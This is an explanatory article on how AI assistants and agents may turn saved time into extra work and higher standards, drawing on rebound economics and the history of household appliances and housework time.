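# AI assistants and what users come to expect of themselves

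## How can a tool that saves time change what people expect of themselves?

An AI assistant is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out tasks a person describes in ordinary words, such as drafting a letter, summarising a file or writing code. People often use an assistant to save time, but they may not end up with more free time. Historians and economists have long asked whether household appliances gave people more free time, and the same question applies to email and smartphones. The answer depends partly on how much work people do once each task is quicker, which in turn depends on what they and the people around them regard as enough.

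Suppose a consultant spends ten hours a week writing a report for a client. With an AI assistant, the report takes five hours, including the time she spends giving instructions and checking the draft. She may stop early, improve the report with more figures and another round of checks, or write a second report. The client may also notice how quickly the work now arrives and ask for two reports. She gains five free hours only if she stops early. Otherwise she can easily work ten hours, as before, and produce more or better work. Economists would call that a rebound of 100%, because the extra work uses up all the time saved.

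*Delegation* here means handing all or part of a task to an assistant while remaining responsible for the result. If a figure in the report is wrong, the client complains to the writer. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, software engineering and research, uses the word differently and treats the agent as "accountable for the result". That may be a sensible way to specify a system, but it does not describe the writer's position. Because she remains responsible, she always has to explain what she wants, read what comes back and correct it. The survey counts this effort as part of the burden of using an agent, and it cites research in which agents of similar accuracy needed different amounts of human checking. So the five hours in the example could be four with one assistant and eight with another.

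A *standard* is the amount, quality or speed of work that a person treats as good enough. The writer's standard might be a twelve-page report by Friday each week. A standard can rise in one respect and stay the same in the others. For example, the writer might still aim to deliver one report by Friday but now expect to trace every figure to its source.

An *availability norm* is a shared expectation about when and how fast a person can be reached. If the client expects the writer to answer within an hour, including on Sundays, the norm applies to her even in a week when no report is due. Unlike a standard, which she can hold privately, an availability norm requires at least two people.

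### From saved time to extra work

Suppose that six months after getting the assistant, the writer produces two reports a week. She might do so for any of three different reasons.

One way is a *price response*, in which people do more of something because it now takes less time, though their preferences and other people's demands haven't changed. Suppose a freelancer has always thought a second weekly report, and the fee it brings, would be worth five hours of her time but not ten. If an AI assistant cuts the work from ten hours to five, she will take on the second report.

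Another cause is a *norm shift*, a rise in what other people expect, which a person faces even if their own preferences haven't changed. The client's other consultants also have assistants, and two reports a week is now the ordinary service. The writer would rather stop after one, but she writes the second to avoid losing the contract.

Or she has undergone a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants or counts as good enough, which may outlast the tool that caused it. Nobody has asked her for a second report, and at the start she did not particularly want to write one. But after months of writing two a week, she feels that a week with only one is half wasted.

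Her calendar and invoices would show ten hours and two reports whether she was meeting a norm, responding to the price, or following a higher standard of her own. An outsider could tell these cases apart only if something changed. For example, the client might sincerely say that one report is plenty, though a second is still welcome at the usual fee. She would then drop the second report at once if she was only meeting a norm, but keep writing it if she was responding to the price or her own standard had risen.

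Suppose the assistant disappears and each report takes ten hours again. If the writer had taken on a second report only because each one took less time, she goes back to one and does not much mind. If her preferences had shifted, she either works twenty hours to keep up her two reports, or writes one and feels that she is letting herself down. If the norm had shifted, she also faces a twenty-hour week, at least until the client's expectations come down, but the pressure comes from the client.

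Real cases will often be mixtures. If enough consultants write more because each report takes less time, clients get used to two reports and a norm forms. A writer who has met that norm for a year may come to want what she at first resented. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A writer under a norm shift might need an agreement with her client or among consultants, and advice about her habits would not help her much. A writer who chooses to do more only because each report takes less time may not need a remedy.

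The cause also doesn't determine whether the second report is good for the writer. A person's *reflective interest* is what they would want for themselves after informed, unhurried thought, rather than what they ask for in the moment. Philosophers disagree about how to define this precisely. A higher standard can be in the writer's reflective interest. If the extra round of checks catches an error that would have cost the client money, she may be glad, on reflection, to have become someone who makes those checks. An assistant can also serve her badly without changing her standard, for instance by making it easy to send a report she has barely read.

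### What current assistants do that earlier tools did not

With tools such as washing machines and spreadsheets, the user picks the task, starts it and decides when it is finished, and the tool speeds up a step in the middle. The first chatbots worked in much the same way, answering the question a person typed and then stopping.

Newer systems take on the whole task. Xu and colleagues describe this change with a measure they call work persistence, which ranges from agents whose responsibility ends when they deliver a result to agents that stay responsible through later stages and events. Their current examples of long work are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. With suitable orchestration, both support jobs that run over several days and sessions, and they do some of the assessing and revising that people used to do. In the survey's example, which is close to the consultant's case,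 a manager asks an agent for a report for a recurring meeting. For the first report, the agent has to find the right records, resolve discrepancies and explain the results. If it is also responsible for later reports, it has to follow revisions, chase missing information and act before each deadline without a new request each time.

Consumer products built on this pattern arrived in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. Anthropic previewed a similar agent, Claude Duet, in October. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that it was available only by waitlist to paying subscribers in the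 United States. The article also described dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, as already popular with consumers. By December 2, dots were available worldwide on ChatGPT's Plus plan.

These agents also propose work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is useful, but it doesn't obviously save time. Many people would never have looked for the refund, so the agent gets them some money back but adds a small, quick task to their day. In another example, the dot helps build a website and a launch video for a side business, then keeps looking for leads as the business grows, and any leads that become customers mean more work for the owner.

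OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch text, presents dots as a way to regain some free time and peace of mind. It also tells readers that bold projects they had lacked the time or support to attempt will begin to feel achievable. A person could have some of each, but an hour spent on a bold project is no longer free. The text also says that a dot learns from working with its user what quality of work that person expects, so the user's standard helps guide the agent's work.

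The sample conversation on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows a morning with such an agent in more detail. The user runs a chain of cafés and is raising money. The agent has rebuilt the pitch deck with the latest quarter's figures. It has also read the biographies of all six partners at the investment firm, looked at their last three consumer deals, predicted two lines of questioning and drafted answers, which it describes as a two-minute read. An owner without an assistant might have skipped most of this work. The work also leaves the user with small tasks that take minutes each: looking over two slides, approving a permit fee and signing off board minutes.

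The consultant opens her computer on Monday and finds that her AI assistant has drafted Friday's report, added an appendix on the client's competitors that she did not request, and suggested that the client might like a short update on Wednesdays. With a spreadsheet, she or her client would have had to think of the appendix first. Now that it is already written, she has to decide to leave it out. If she includes one three weeks in a row, the client may well expect one in the fourth.

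How far this goes depends on what the agent may do without asking. Xu and colleagues distinguish between collecting a missing input, recommending a conclusion, approving a release and accepting a new commitment. They argue that an agent should come back to the user when a new choice or commitment falls outside what the user delegated. Under that rule, the Wednesday update stays a suggestion until the writer says yes, though she can still say yes too easily. The companies' pages are evidence of what they designed these products to do, but they include no measurements of how users' hours or standards change.

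### How researchers measure time

Researchers need a record of people's hours to find out whether an assistant frees time or fills it, but the usual records all have gaps.

| Method | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time diary | The activities of a day, in order, in short intervals | Brief interruptions; the rest of that person's week |
| Recall survey | A person's own estimate of their hours in a usual or recent week | Anything the person forgets, rounds or counts twice |
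| Software logs | Time-stamped activity on a device or in an app | Thinking, talking and work on paper; whether a person or an agent was active |
| Payroll records | The hours an employer paid for | Unpaid evenings; most changes in the hours of salaried staff |

Recall is the cheapest method and the least reliable for a whole week. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, cites several studies in which people's estimates for their activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours, though a week has only 168. This happens partly because a question like "How much time do you usually spend on housework in a week?" leaves the respondent to decide what counts as housework and what a usual week is, and nothing makes the answers add up to 168 hours. In a diary, each day's entries must total 24 hours.

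People recall their hours more accurately when asked only about paid work, though researchers dispute how much more accurately. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared American and Belgian workers' estimates with diaries and found the estimates 5 to 10 percent too high. Frazis and Stewart (2014), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reexamined the American data in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* and found errors in the main table, including a set of averages that was possible only if men made up minus 14 percent of the sample. In their own calculation, the result depended on the question. On average, people overestimated by 3.7 hours when the American Time Use Survey asked for their *usual* weekly hours, and underestimated by 0.9 hours when the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, asked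 how many hours they had *actually* worked the week before.

The household survey and the time-use survey ask about usual hours in the same words, yet the overestimate was 1.7 hours larger in the time-use survey. Frazis and Stewart suspect that practice is part of the reason, since some respondents to the household survey had by then answered the question up to eight times. If users say that an AI assistant saves them an hour or two a week, the claimed saving is about as large as this difference. Comparing the same people's answers to the same question before and after they get the assistant cancels out a constant error, but it doesn't help if the assistant changes the error, as it might if work that feels easier also feels shorter.

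People who report very long weeks overestimate their hours the most, compared with their diaries. Frazis and Stewart explain that this can happen even if hard workers don't exaggerate, because a reported figure is the true figure plus an error. Suppose two people both work 40 hours, and one says 40 while the other says 55. Only the one who exaggerates is counted among the 55-hour workers, so that group will look prone to exaggeration even if people who truly work 55 hours report it accurately. A study that sorts AI users by the hours they claim to work would have the same problem.

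Average times recorded in diaries agree well with independent evidence. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 148 adults in Oxfordshire, who kept a paper diary in ten-minute slots for a day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. For the 131 people with usable records of both kinds, the average time in eight of ten kinds of activity, including paid work, differed by less than 10 percent between diary and camera. Individual diaries were less exact, with significant differences in four of the ten. However, 72 percent of the volunteers had been to university, compared with 28 percent of the British population.

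The largest mismatch was in eating, which took 54 minutes a day in the diaries and 72 on camera. Harms and colleagues attribute it to how the two methods record simultaneous activities, such as checking email over breakfast. They also note that ten-minute slots can hide very short acts, like looking at a text message, so they asked people to write these in as secondary activities. This weakness matters for assistants that work in the background. If someone approves an agent's request eight times in an evening, for half a minute each, a diary might miss those four minutes of work and show an uninterrupted evening with the family.

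Researchers also learn little about anyone's week from a one-day diary. As *Measuring Time at Work* (1998) points out, they have to build an artificial week out of different people's weekdays and weekends. That is good enough for a population average, but it cannot show whether the consultant who finished early on Thursday made up for it on Sunday. One alternative is experience sampling, in which a wristwatch beeps at random moments over a week and the wearer notes what they are doing, so nobody has to remember a whole day.

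Software logs are appealing for studying AI at work because they cover every day and record even half-minute approvals, but agents make them harder to interpret. In Anthropic's sample conversation, the rebuilt pitch deck is timestamped 5:48 a.m. Unless a log of the owner's files separated the agent's edits from the owner's, a researcher could think the owner was working before dawn rather than sleeping. Payroll records, by contrast, would miss changes in a salaried writer's hours, because they would show the same contracted week whether she went home early or stayed to write the second report.

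## When a task gets quicker, how much of the saved time comes back as more work?

Economists first studied rebound in the use of fuel and later applied the idea to time. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would use up Britain's coal sooner, and called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas". When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it and investors build more furnaces. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton to less than a third, yet burned ten times as much in total. Their output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Fuel economy can't explain all of that growth, because railways and a rising population would have needed more iron anyway.

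Jevons took the principle from labour-saving machinery, so it concerned working time from the start. He noted that seamstresses often earned more after the sewing machine arrived, because sewing became cheaper and customers wanted more of it.

According to the short history in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2013), the subject then received little attention until 1980, when Daniel Khazzoom argued that efficiency standards for household appliances would save less energy than engineers calculated, because people would use the appliances more once they were cheaper to run. Leonard Brookes made a similar case for whole economies in the 1990s. The *Second Report* of the British House of Lords' Select Committee on Science and Technology describes the resulting "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate", which holds that greater efficiency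 may reduce energy use in a single home or firm but raises it across the economy. *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* (Saunders, 1992) showed that standard growth theory allows this outcome under fairly reasonable conditions, but did not prove that it happens.

### From fuel to hours

Economists could apply the same reasoning to time only by treating it as part of the cost of an activity. Becker (1965) did this in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, which describes a household as a small factory that combines goods and hours to make the things its members want. The full cost of a meal is the price of the ingredients plus the value of the time it takes to cook and eat. If cooking gets quicker, the full cost falls, and people may cook more often, just as they might if food became cheaper.

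In *Technological progress and sustainable development*, Binswanger (2001) warned that a 1 percent gain in efficiency often cuts the use of a resource by far less than 1 percent, and sometimes increases it. He added that the same should hold for time. In *Time-saving innovations and their impact on energy use*, Binswanger (2004) concluded that if this effect is strong, households may save no time even though they keep buying time-saving devices.

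Households may have good reason to keep buying time-saving appliances. Becker observed in *Nobel Lecture* that time becomes more valuable as goods become more plentiful, because a richer person has more things to do in the same 24 hours. He cited the economist Staffan Linder's 1970 work as another early study of the problem. A rich household therefore has many possible uses besides rest for an hour saved on laundry.

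In *Busy, Wise and Idle Time*, Jalas (2006) revisits the "time use rebound effect" he proposed in a 2002 article. Households that paid a business to do their chores would spend the freed hours on paid work or other activities, all of which use energy. Jalas calls the idea "no more than a suggestion" because he had not worked out which activities people would choose. Counting every activity made sense because he was interested in energy. A study of free time should count only the hours that go back into work, since people always spend 24 hours a day on something and counting every activity would always give a rebound of 100%.

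Economists call the saved hours that go back into the same task *direct rebound* and those that go into other tasks *indirect rebound*. If the consultant saves five hours on her report, she might spend two on more reports and two on finding new clients, and take one off. Her direct and indirect rebound would each be 40%, and she would keep 20% of the saved time for herself.

### The effect on a ten-hour task

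The size of the direct rebound depends on how much more of a task people do when it gets quicker. Economists measure this response with an *elasticity*, written *e* below. If *e* is 0.5, the consultant writes about 0.5 percent more reports when each report takes 1 percent less time.

Suppose the time per report falls by a share *s*, so that each one takes (1 − *s*) of the time it used to. With a constant elasticity, the number of reports is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Total time is the time per report multiplied by the number of reports, so it becomes

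(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

of what it was. For the consultant's weekly ten-hour report, which the assistant halves, *s* is 0.5 and the expected saving is five hours.

| Elasticity *e* | Reports a week | Hours a week | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 146% (backfire) |

With an elasticity of 0.5, she writes about seven reports every five weeks, and the extra reports take up 2.1 of the five hours she saved. At 1, they take up all the time she saved. Above 1, she spends more time on reports than she did before she had the assistant, which economists call backfire.

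Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, give a version of this rule for small changes, in which the rebound equals the elasticity. For large changes the two differ. If an assistant cuts the time for a report from ten hours to one and *e* is 0.5, the consultant writes about three reports in a little over three hours. The extra reports take up only 24% of the nine hours she could have saved. As long as the elasticity is below 1, a smaller share of the saved time therefore goes to extra work when the saving is very large.

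However, the elasticity is unlikely to stay constant. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give the example of heating. People in cold homes turn the heating up when it gets cheaper, but few want a room much above 22°C. Similarly, a client can read only a limited number of reports.

The elasticity also depends on how much of the full cost is time. Suppose a home-cooked meal takes $6 of ingredients and an hour that the cook values at $12. A gadget that halves the cooking time lowers the full cost by a third, from $18 to $12. If the number of meals has an elasticity of 1 with respect to the full cost, someone who cooked four meals a week now cooks six, in three hours instead of four. The gadget could have saved two hours but saves only one, so the rebound is 50%. If the ingredients were free, the rebound would be 100%.

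If the client pays by the report, an assistant that doubles the consultant's speed also doubles her hourly earnings. Becker describes two opposite effects of higher earnings. Each hour off now costs her more in lost fees, which is a reason to work more, but she is also richer and can afford more time off. He concludes that economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will be larger.

### Cheaper machines at home

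Ramey reaches a similar conclusion about household appliances with a model in which a household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure. It makes home goods, such as clean clothes and cooked meals, by combining machines *K* with hours of housework *H*:

home goods = [*θK*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)*H*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* is the weight of machines in production, and *ρ*, which must be below 1, reflects how easily machines can replace labour. The household does *M* hours of paid work at a wage *w*, and uses this income to rent its machines at a price *q* and to pay for everything it buys in shops.

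The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*). This is the percentage by which the household raises its ratio of machines to housework hours when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to its time. If the household makes the best choice it can, its hours satisfy

*M*/*H* = *a* + *b*(*w*/*q*)^(σ − 1)

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that do not depend on prices. When machines get cheaper, *w*/*q* rises. If σ is above 1, paid hours then rise relative to housework. If σ is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same, and if σ is below 1, housework rises relative to paid work.

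Suppose the price of machines halves for a household that does 45 hours of paid work and 15 hours of housework a week, with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *w*/*q* = 1. Housework falls to 10 hours if σ is 2, stays at 15 if σ is 1, and rises to 17.6 if σ is 0.5. σ might be low in a home where the washing machine cleans the clothes but someone still has to sort, hang and iron them. When machines get cheaper, the household washes more clothes, and each extra load means more ironing.

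The household works 60 hours in total in all three cases. Ramey uses a logarithmic utility function, which makes the household keep a fixed share of its time for leisure whatever machines cost. In this model, appliances can move people from housework to paid work but cannot give them more leisure. With other assumptions about preferences, leisure could rise or fall.

Ramey also describes a model by Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan in which the important choice is between home goods and market goods, such as a home-cooked dinner and a restaurant meal. In that model, better home technology raises paid hours only if the two are complements, meaning people want more of one when they have more of the other. Economists therefore can't predict from theory alone whether better machines will reduce housework, and Ramey uses historical time diaries to find out whether they did.

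An AI assistant raises the same problem. If the consultant must spend two hours checking each draft, no matter how quickly the assistant writes it, the assistant is a poor substitute for that work, and more drafts mean more hours of checking.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have few direct measurements of how much saved time goes back into the same activity. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell suggest that people with faster transport may use some or all of the saved time to travel further, but they wrote in 2006 that economists lacked good data on time use and time efficiency.

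In energy economics, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell report typical long-run price elasticities of demand of 0.3 to 0.4 in size, which would imply that people take back 30 to 40 percent of the savings from greater efficiency. They think many such estimates are too high. One reason is that people insulate their homes when energy prices rise but don't remove the insulation when prices fall, so studies of periods with rising prices find a stronger response. Borenstein's illustrative calculations for cars and lighting suggest that this rebound offsets a significant part of the savings but is unlikely to exceed them.

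The rebound from saving time could be larger than the rebound from saving energy. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite figures for American car travel in which the driver's time was worth more than three times the cost of running the car and more than six times the cost of the fuel. At those ratios, halving the fuel a trip needs would lower the combined cost of time and running the car by about 6 percent. Halving the time would lower it by almost 40 percent, so drivers have a much stronger reason to travel further when trips get quicker than when they use less fuel.

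Studies of rebound also have to account for people choosing their own tools. Someone who expects to drive long distances has more reason to buy an efficient car, so a simple comparison makes it look as if efficient cars cause long drives. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell describe research by Small and Van Dender in which a method that did not correct for this problem overstated the rebound for car travel by 88 percent in the short run and 53 percent in the long run, though other factors may have contributed. People with the most work may likewise be the first to get an AI assistant, so a survey finding that heavy users worked longer hours would not by itself show that the assistant had lengthened their week.

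A wrong estimate of the time saved can also distort the measured rebound. Hilty et al. (2006), in *Rebound effects of progress in information technology*, questioned the assumption that office workers use their time more efficiently when they get a more powerful computer. Suppose the consultant's assistant is expected to cut a report from ten hours to five, but with checking the report takes eight. If *e* is 0.5, she ends up working 8.9 hours a week on slightly more reports. Her rebound is 47% of the two hours she could have saved. A researcher who assumed a five-hour saving would calculate a rebound of 79%, and would mistake the time she spent correcting the assistant's errors for a wish to do more.

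### When the standard rises too

The formula describes a price response, so it applies only if preferences and other people's demands stay fixed. A change in the standard itself needs another term. Let *m* be the factor by which the consultant's idea of enough work has grown, either because she wants it or because her client does. Total time then becomes

*m* × (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no change in the standard, she worked 7.1 hours. If the standard rises by 30 percent, she works 9.2 hours and her rebound goes from 41% to 84%. If it rises by half, she works 10.6 hours, more than before she had the assistant. The standard has to rise by only 41 percent to use up everything she would have saved. The effect on her hours is the same if she writes no more reports but spends longer on each.

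A higher standard also makes it hard to estimate the elasticity from hours alone. Suppose the consultant's reports take half as long and she now writes two a week. A researcher who ignored her standard would estimate an elasticity of 1, but an elasticity of 0.5 and a standard 41 percent higher would produce the same result. If she lost the assistant, she would go back to ten hours in the first case but need about 14 in the second.

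### Whether the extra work leaves people better off

A pure price response leaves the consultant better off by her own standards, even if she works longer hours. With the assistant, she can still write one report, collect the same fee and finish five hours early. If her preferences haven't changed and she chooses to write two and a half reports instead, she must prefer that to finishing early, which was already better than her old week. Borenstein makes the same point about energy, describing rebound as people adjusting their choices to new prices and incomes, which standard economics would count as a gain in welfare. The argument depends on her knowing what the extra work will involve and being able to stop when she wants to.

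If clients come to expect more work once a task gets quicker, workers can lose the option of finishing early. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the time a freelancer needs for a report from ten hours to five, and her client now expects three reports a week for the fee that used to buy one. She works fifteen hours instead of ten and earns no more. Accepting may still be better than losing the contract, but she was better off before anyone had an assistant. If the client paid for each extra report, she might come out ahead.

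After her preferences shift, she can still stop at one report, but whether she should may depend on whether her old or new preferences are used to judge. The price-response argument compares her options using a single set of preferences, so it can't be used to decide which set should count.

Some economists object that "rebound" is only a new name for ordinary demand, since people generally buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Ramey makes a related argument about the "Cowan Paradox", the historian Joel Mokyr's name for the claim that housework did not decline as appliances spread. She sees no paradox, because standard theory allows housework to rise, fall or stay the same. The objection is correct when people are responding only to price, and the term "rebound" is useful mainly for checking promises about saved time. If a company tells its staff that an AI assistant will save them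 five hours a week, the staff can reasonably ask how many of those hours they will keep.

The objection does not cover changes in the standard. A demand curve shows how much people want at each price, given their preferences. When the standard rises, the whole curve moves. Jalas criticises economists on this point, saying that talk of rebound has been "a safe form of moderate self-criticism" because it lets them discuss where the savings go without asking where people's preferences come from.

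## Did household appliances give people time back?

Between 1920 and 1960, most American families got electricity, hot running water, a gas or electric stove and a washing machine. Yet full-time housewives did about as many hours of housework in 1965 as in the 1920s, though researchers have argued for fifty years about whether this is true and what explains it. Daminger returned to the debate in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* because of speculation about AI tools in the home.

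The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1976) found that middle-class American housewives took on more jobs between the world wars, although sociologists had assumed that industrial technology left modern housewives with very little to do. Her evidence in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* came from articles and advertisements in the women's magazines of the period. In her book *More Work for Mother* (1983), she argued that appliances removed much of the drudgery of housework but did not shorten it. By 1950, a housewife could achieve by herself the middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four in 1850.

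An appliance can reduce drudgery without reducing the time a chore takes. An early electric washer spared a housewife the scrubbing, but as Cowan points out, she still had to stand beside it, start and stop it, add the soap and feed the clothes through a wringer.

The best-known figures come from Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974). With money from a 1925 federal law, researchers had collected week-long diaries from more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms. Vanek compared twelve of the resulting studies with a national diary survey from 1965. Women with jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers, but women without jobs did as much. Vanek and at least five of the original researchers also noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

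Ramey breaks down the weekly hours of three groups of housewives, whose households all had just over four people:

| Task | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| House and grounds | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Childcare and care of adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
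| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

These hours exclude farm work. Including it, farm housewives in Oregon, for example, worked 63.7 hours a week, according to the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*. The totals in the table are almost equal, but housewives in 1965 spent 11.5 fewer hours on food, the house and clothing than farm housewives had in the 1920s, and 11.7 more on everything else.

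### Where the saved hours went

Some of the saved time went into cleaner homes and clothes. *Less Work For Mother?*, a later article by Cowan in Invention & Technology, gives examples. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly. Families also moved into larger homes with more carpet, which they vacuumed weekly or even daily, while people had once beaten their rugs twice a year.

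By the 1980s, the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose slightly, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964, so the rebound was more than 100%. The drop in time spent on clothing care in the table therefore probably came mostly from less sewing and mending.

It is hard to know how much of the extra washing came from higher standards. In 1976 Cowan called the rise in standards likely but "not something that can be proved", because few people thought such habits worth writing down. The 1920s magazines she studied are full of guilt and embarrassment, for instance about sending children to school in soiled clothes. A mother who washed more because the neighbours might notice faced a norm shift. If she came to see clean clothes as a way of loving her family, as the magazines encouraged, that was a preference shift.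 Cowan suspected that advertisers encouraged both changes but didn't start them, though she called this a hypothesis. She also conceded that the guilt might reflect new advertising techniques more than readers' feelings.

Housewives also took over work that their families used to pay for. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, so the ratio went from one servant for every 11 households to one for every 17. Immigration restrictions then reduced the supply further. Many families had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry. Buying a washing machine looked cheaper than paying someone every week, because the housewife's labour was unpaid. She then spent more time on laundry than before, even if the machine was much faster than the laundress.

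Ramey estimates that servants worked an average of eight hours a week per household in 1900 and only one hour by 1950. Taking over those seven hours of work could have used up much of the time that appliances saved housewives. In the 1920s, two wives in Muncie, Indiana, told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." Most families had no maid to begin with, so their extra work more likely came from larger homes and higher standards.

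The car gave housewives more errands. Before most families had one, the iceman, the milkman, the grocer and the doctor came to the door. As more housewives learned to drive, businesses found they could stop delivering, especially during the Depression. The Invention & Technology article quotes a time-use expert who reported in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Even a woman who preferred delivery had to fetch her groceries once the grocer stopped coming.

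Childcare grew too, although families had fewer children. By the 1920s, a middle-class mother might sterilise bottles, weigh her baby every day, consult teachers and drive her children to music lessons. Earlier generations of mothers had done little of this.

Finally, housewives lost help from relatives. Cowan counts unmarried daughters, aunts and grandparents among the unpaid workers who disappeared from the home, some because they found jobs in town. Housewives took over less work from husbands and children, at least after 1920. Husbands in the 1920s did only two or three hours of housework a week, and later did more. Ramey compared eight studies spanning seventy years and found that children's hours of housework had hardly changed.

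### Counting everyone's work

If a housewife loses her helpers, her own hours can stay the same while the total labour in her home falls. John Leeds surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914, and the housewives estimated that they did 56 hours of housework a week. Servants and other family members did another 46, for a total of 102. If one of these families later replaced its helpers with machines and the housewife still worked 56 hours, the household's total labour would fall by 45 percent. These families were fairly prosperous and all lived in houses, so an average family would have had less help to replace.

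The economist Stanley Lebergott misread this survey. Ramey checked the original and found that he had used the table for the whole household, including servants, as though it described the housewife alone. His other source was the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had only assumed her figures for a hypothetical example. Lebergott concluded that housewives' work fell by around 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and many economists repeated his figures. Ramey estimates a fall of six hours a week over nearly the same period.

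There was no nationally representative diary survey before 1965, so Ramey built her early estimates from local studies. For housewives, she used diaries that Maud Wilson had collected, mostly in the 1920s, and calculated how hours varied with children and education. A housewife with no children and at least some high school worked about 44 hours a week at home. Each child added almost two hours, and the youngest added another 17 if under one, or 7 if between one and five. Women who had not reached high school worked about six hours more. Ramey then combined these results with census data on families in each decade. For other groups she relied on smaller studies, so those early estimates are less certain.

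| Average weekly housework | 1900 | 1965 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

Women's hours fell by about six before 1965 and by almost twelve after that, while men's rose by thirteen over the whole period. Women still do about twice as much housework as men, according to The Society Pages, and the gap stopped narrowing in the mid-1990s.

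The average for the whole population rose by about two hours, partly because children, who do little housework, fell from 40 percent of the population in 1900 to 25 percent in 2005. Among adults under 65, the average fell slightly, from 24.7 hours to 23.2. The average household did 38 percent less housework in 2005 than in 1900, but it also had 44 percent fewer people.

Ramey's estimates are most reliable from the 1920s onward. As a check, she used data from 1965 to predict the hours of Wilson's housewives and got 51.8, close to the 52.7 they had recorded. For 1900 she assumed that a woman worked the same hours as a woman in the 1920s with a similar family and education. If better stoves and running water had already saved time by the 1920s, her estimate for 1900 would be too low. Her estimate of 56.7 hours for 1910 is close to Leeds's figure of 56, which supports the assumption, but his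 housewives were relying on memory.

### Evidence that appliances saved time

Machines clearly reduce the time it takes to do a given load of laundry. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) describes a 1945–46 study of 12 American farm wives. Washing a 38-pound load by hand took about four hours, and ironing it took another four and a half. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a water heater, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three-quarters. The total fell from 8.5 hours to less than 2.5, so a woman with the machines would have had to do about three and a half times as much laundry to spend as long on it as before. The researchers kept the load the same, so these figures don't include any extra laundry people might do because it had become quicker.

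Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, argue that women's weekly housework time also fell. They recovered many of the original farm diaries from the US National Archives, matched more than 93 percent of the women to census records, and compared the diaries with later ones across 85 years. The time rural women spent cooking and cleaning declined throughout, and increases in childcare and shopping offset only part of the decline.

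To find out why, Gershuny and Harms separated changes in women's circumstances, such as having fewer children or a paid job, from changes in how women in the same circumstances used their time. Using this method, called Oaxaca decomposition, they attributed most of the shift to these changes in behaviour. They think labour-saving technology was part of the reason, but buying ready-made food and clothing would also appear as a change in behaviour.

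The disagreement with Vanek is partly about dates and definitions. Even Ramey's table shows a decline before 1965 if housework means only food, cleaning and clothing. Vanek's comparison also ended just before a steep drop. Between 1965 and 1975, married housewives cut their housework by eight hours a week, or seven after Ramey adjusted for family and education. Laundry and clothing accounted for three of those hours, and cooking and washing up for two. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than vacuum cleaners and washing machines had, but she also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes.

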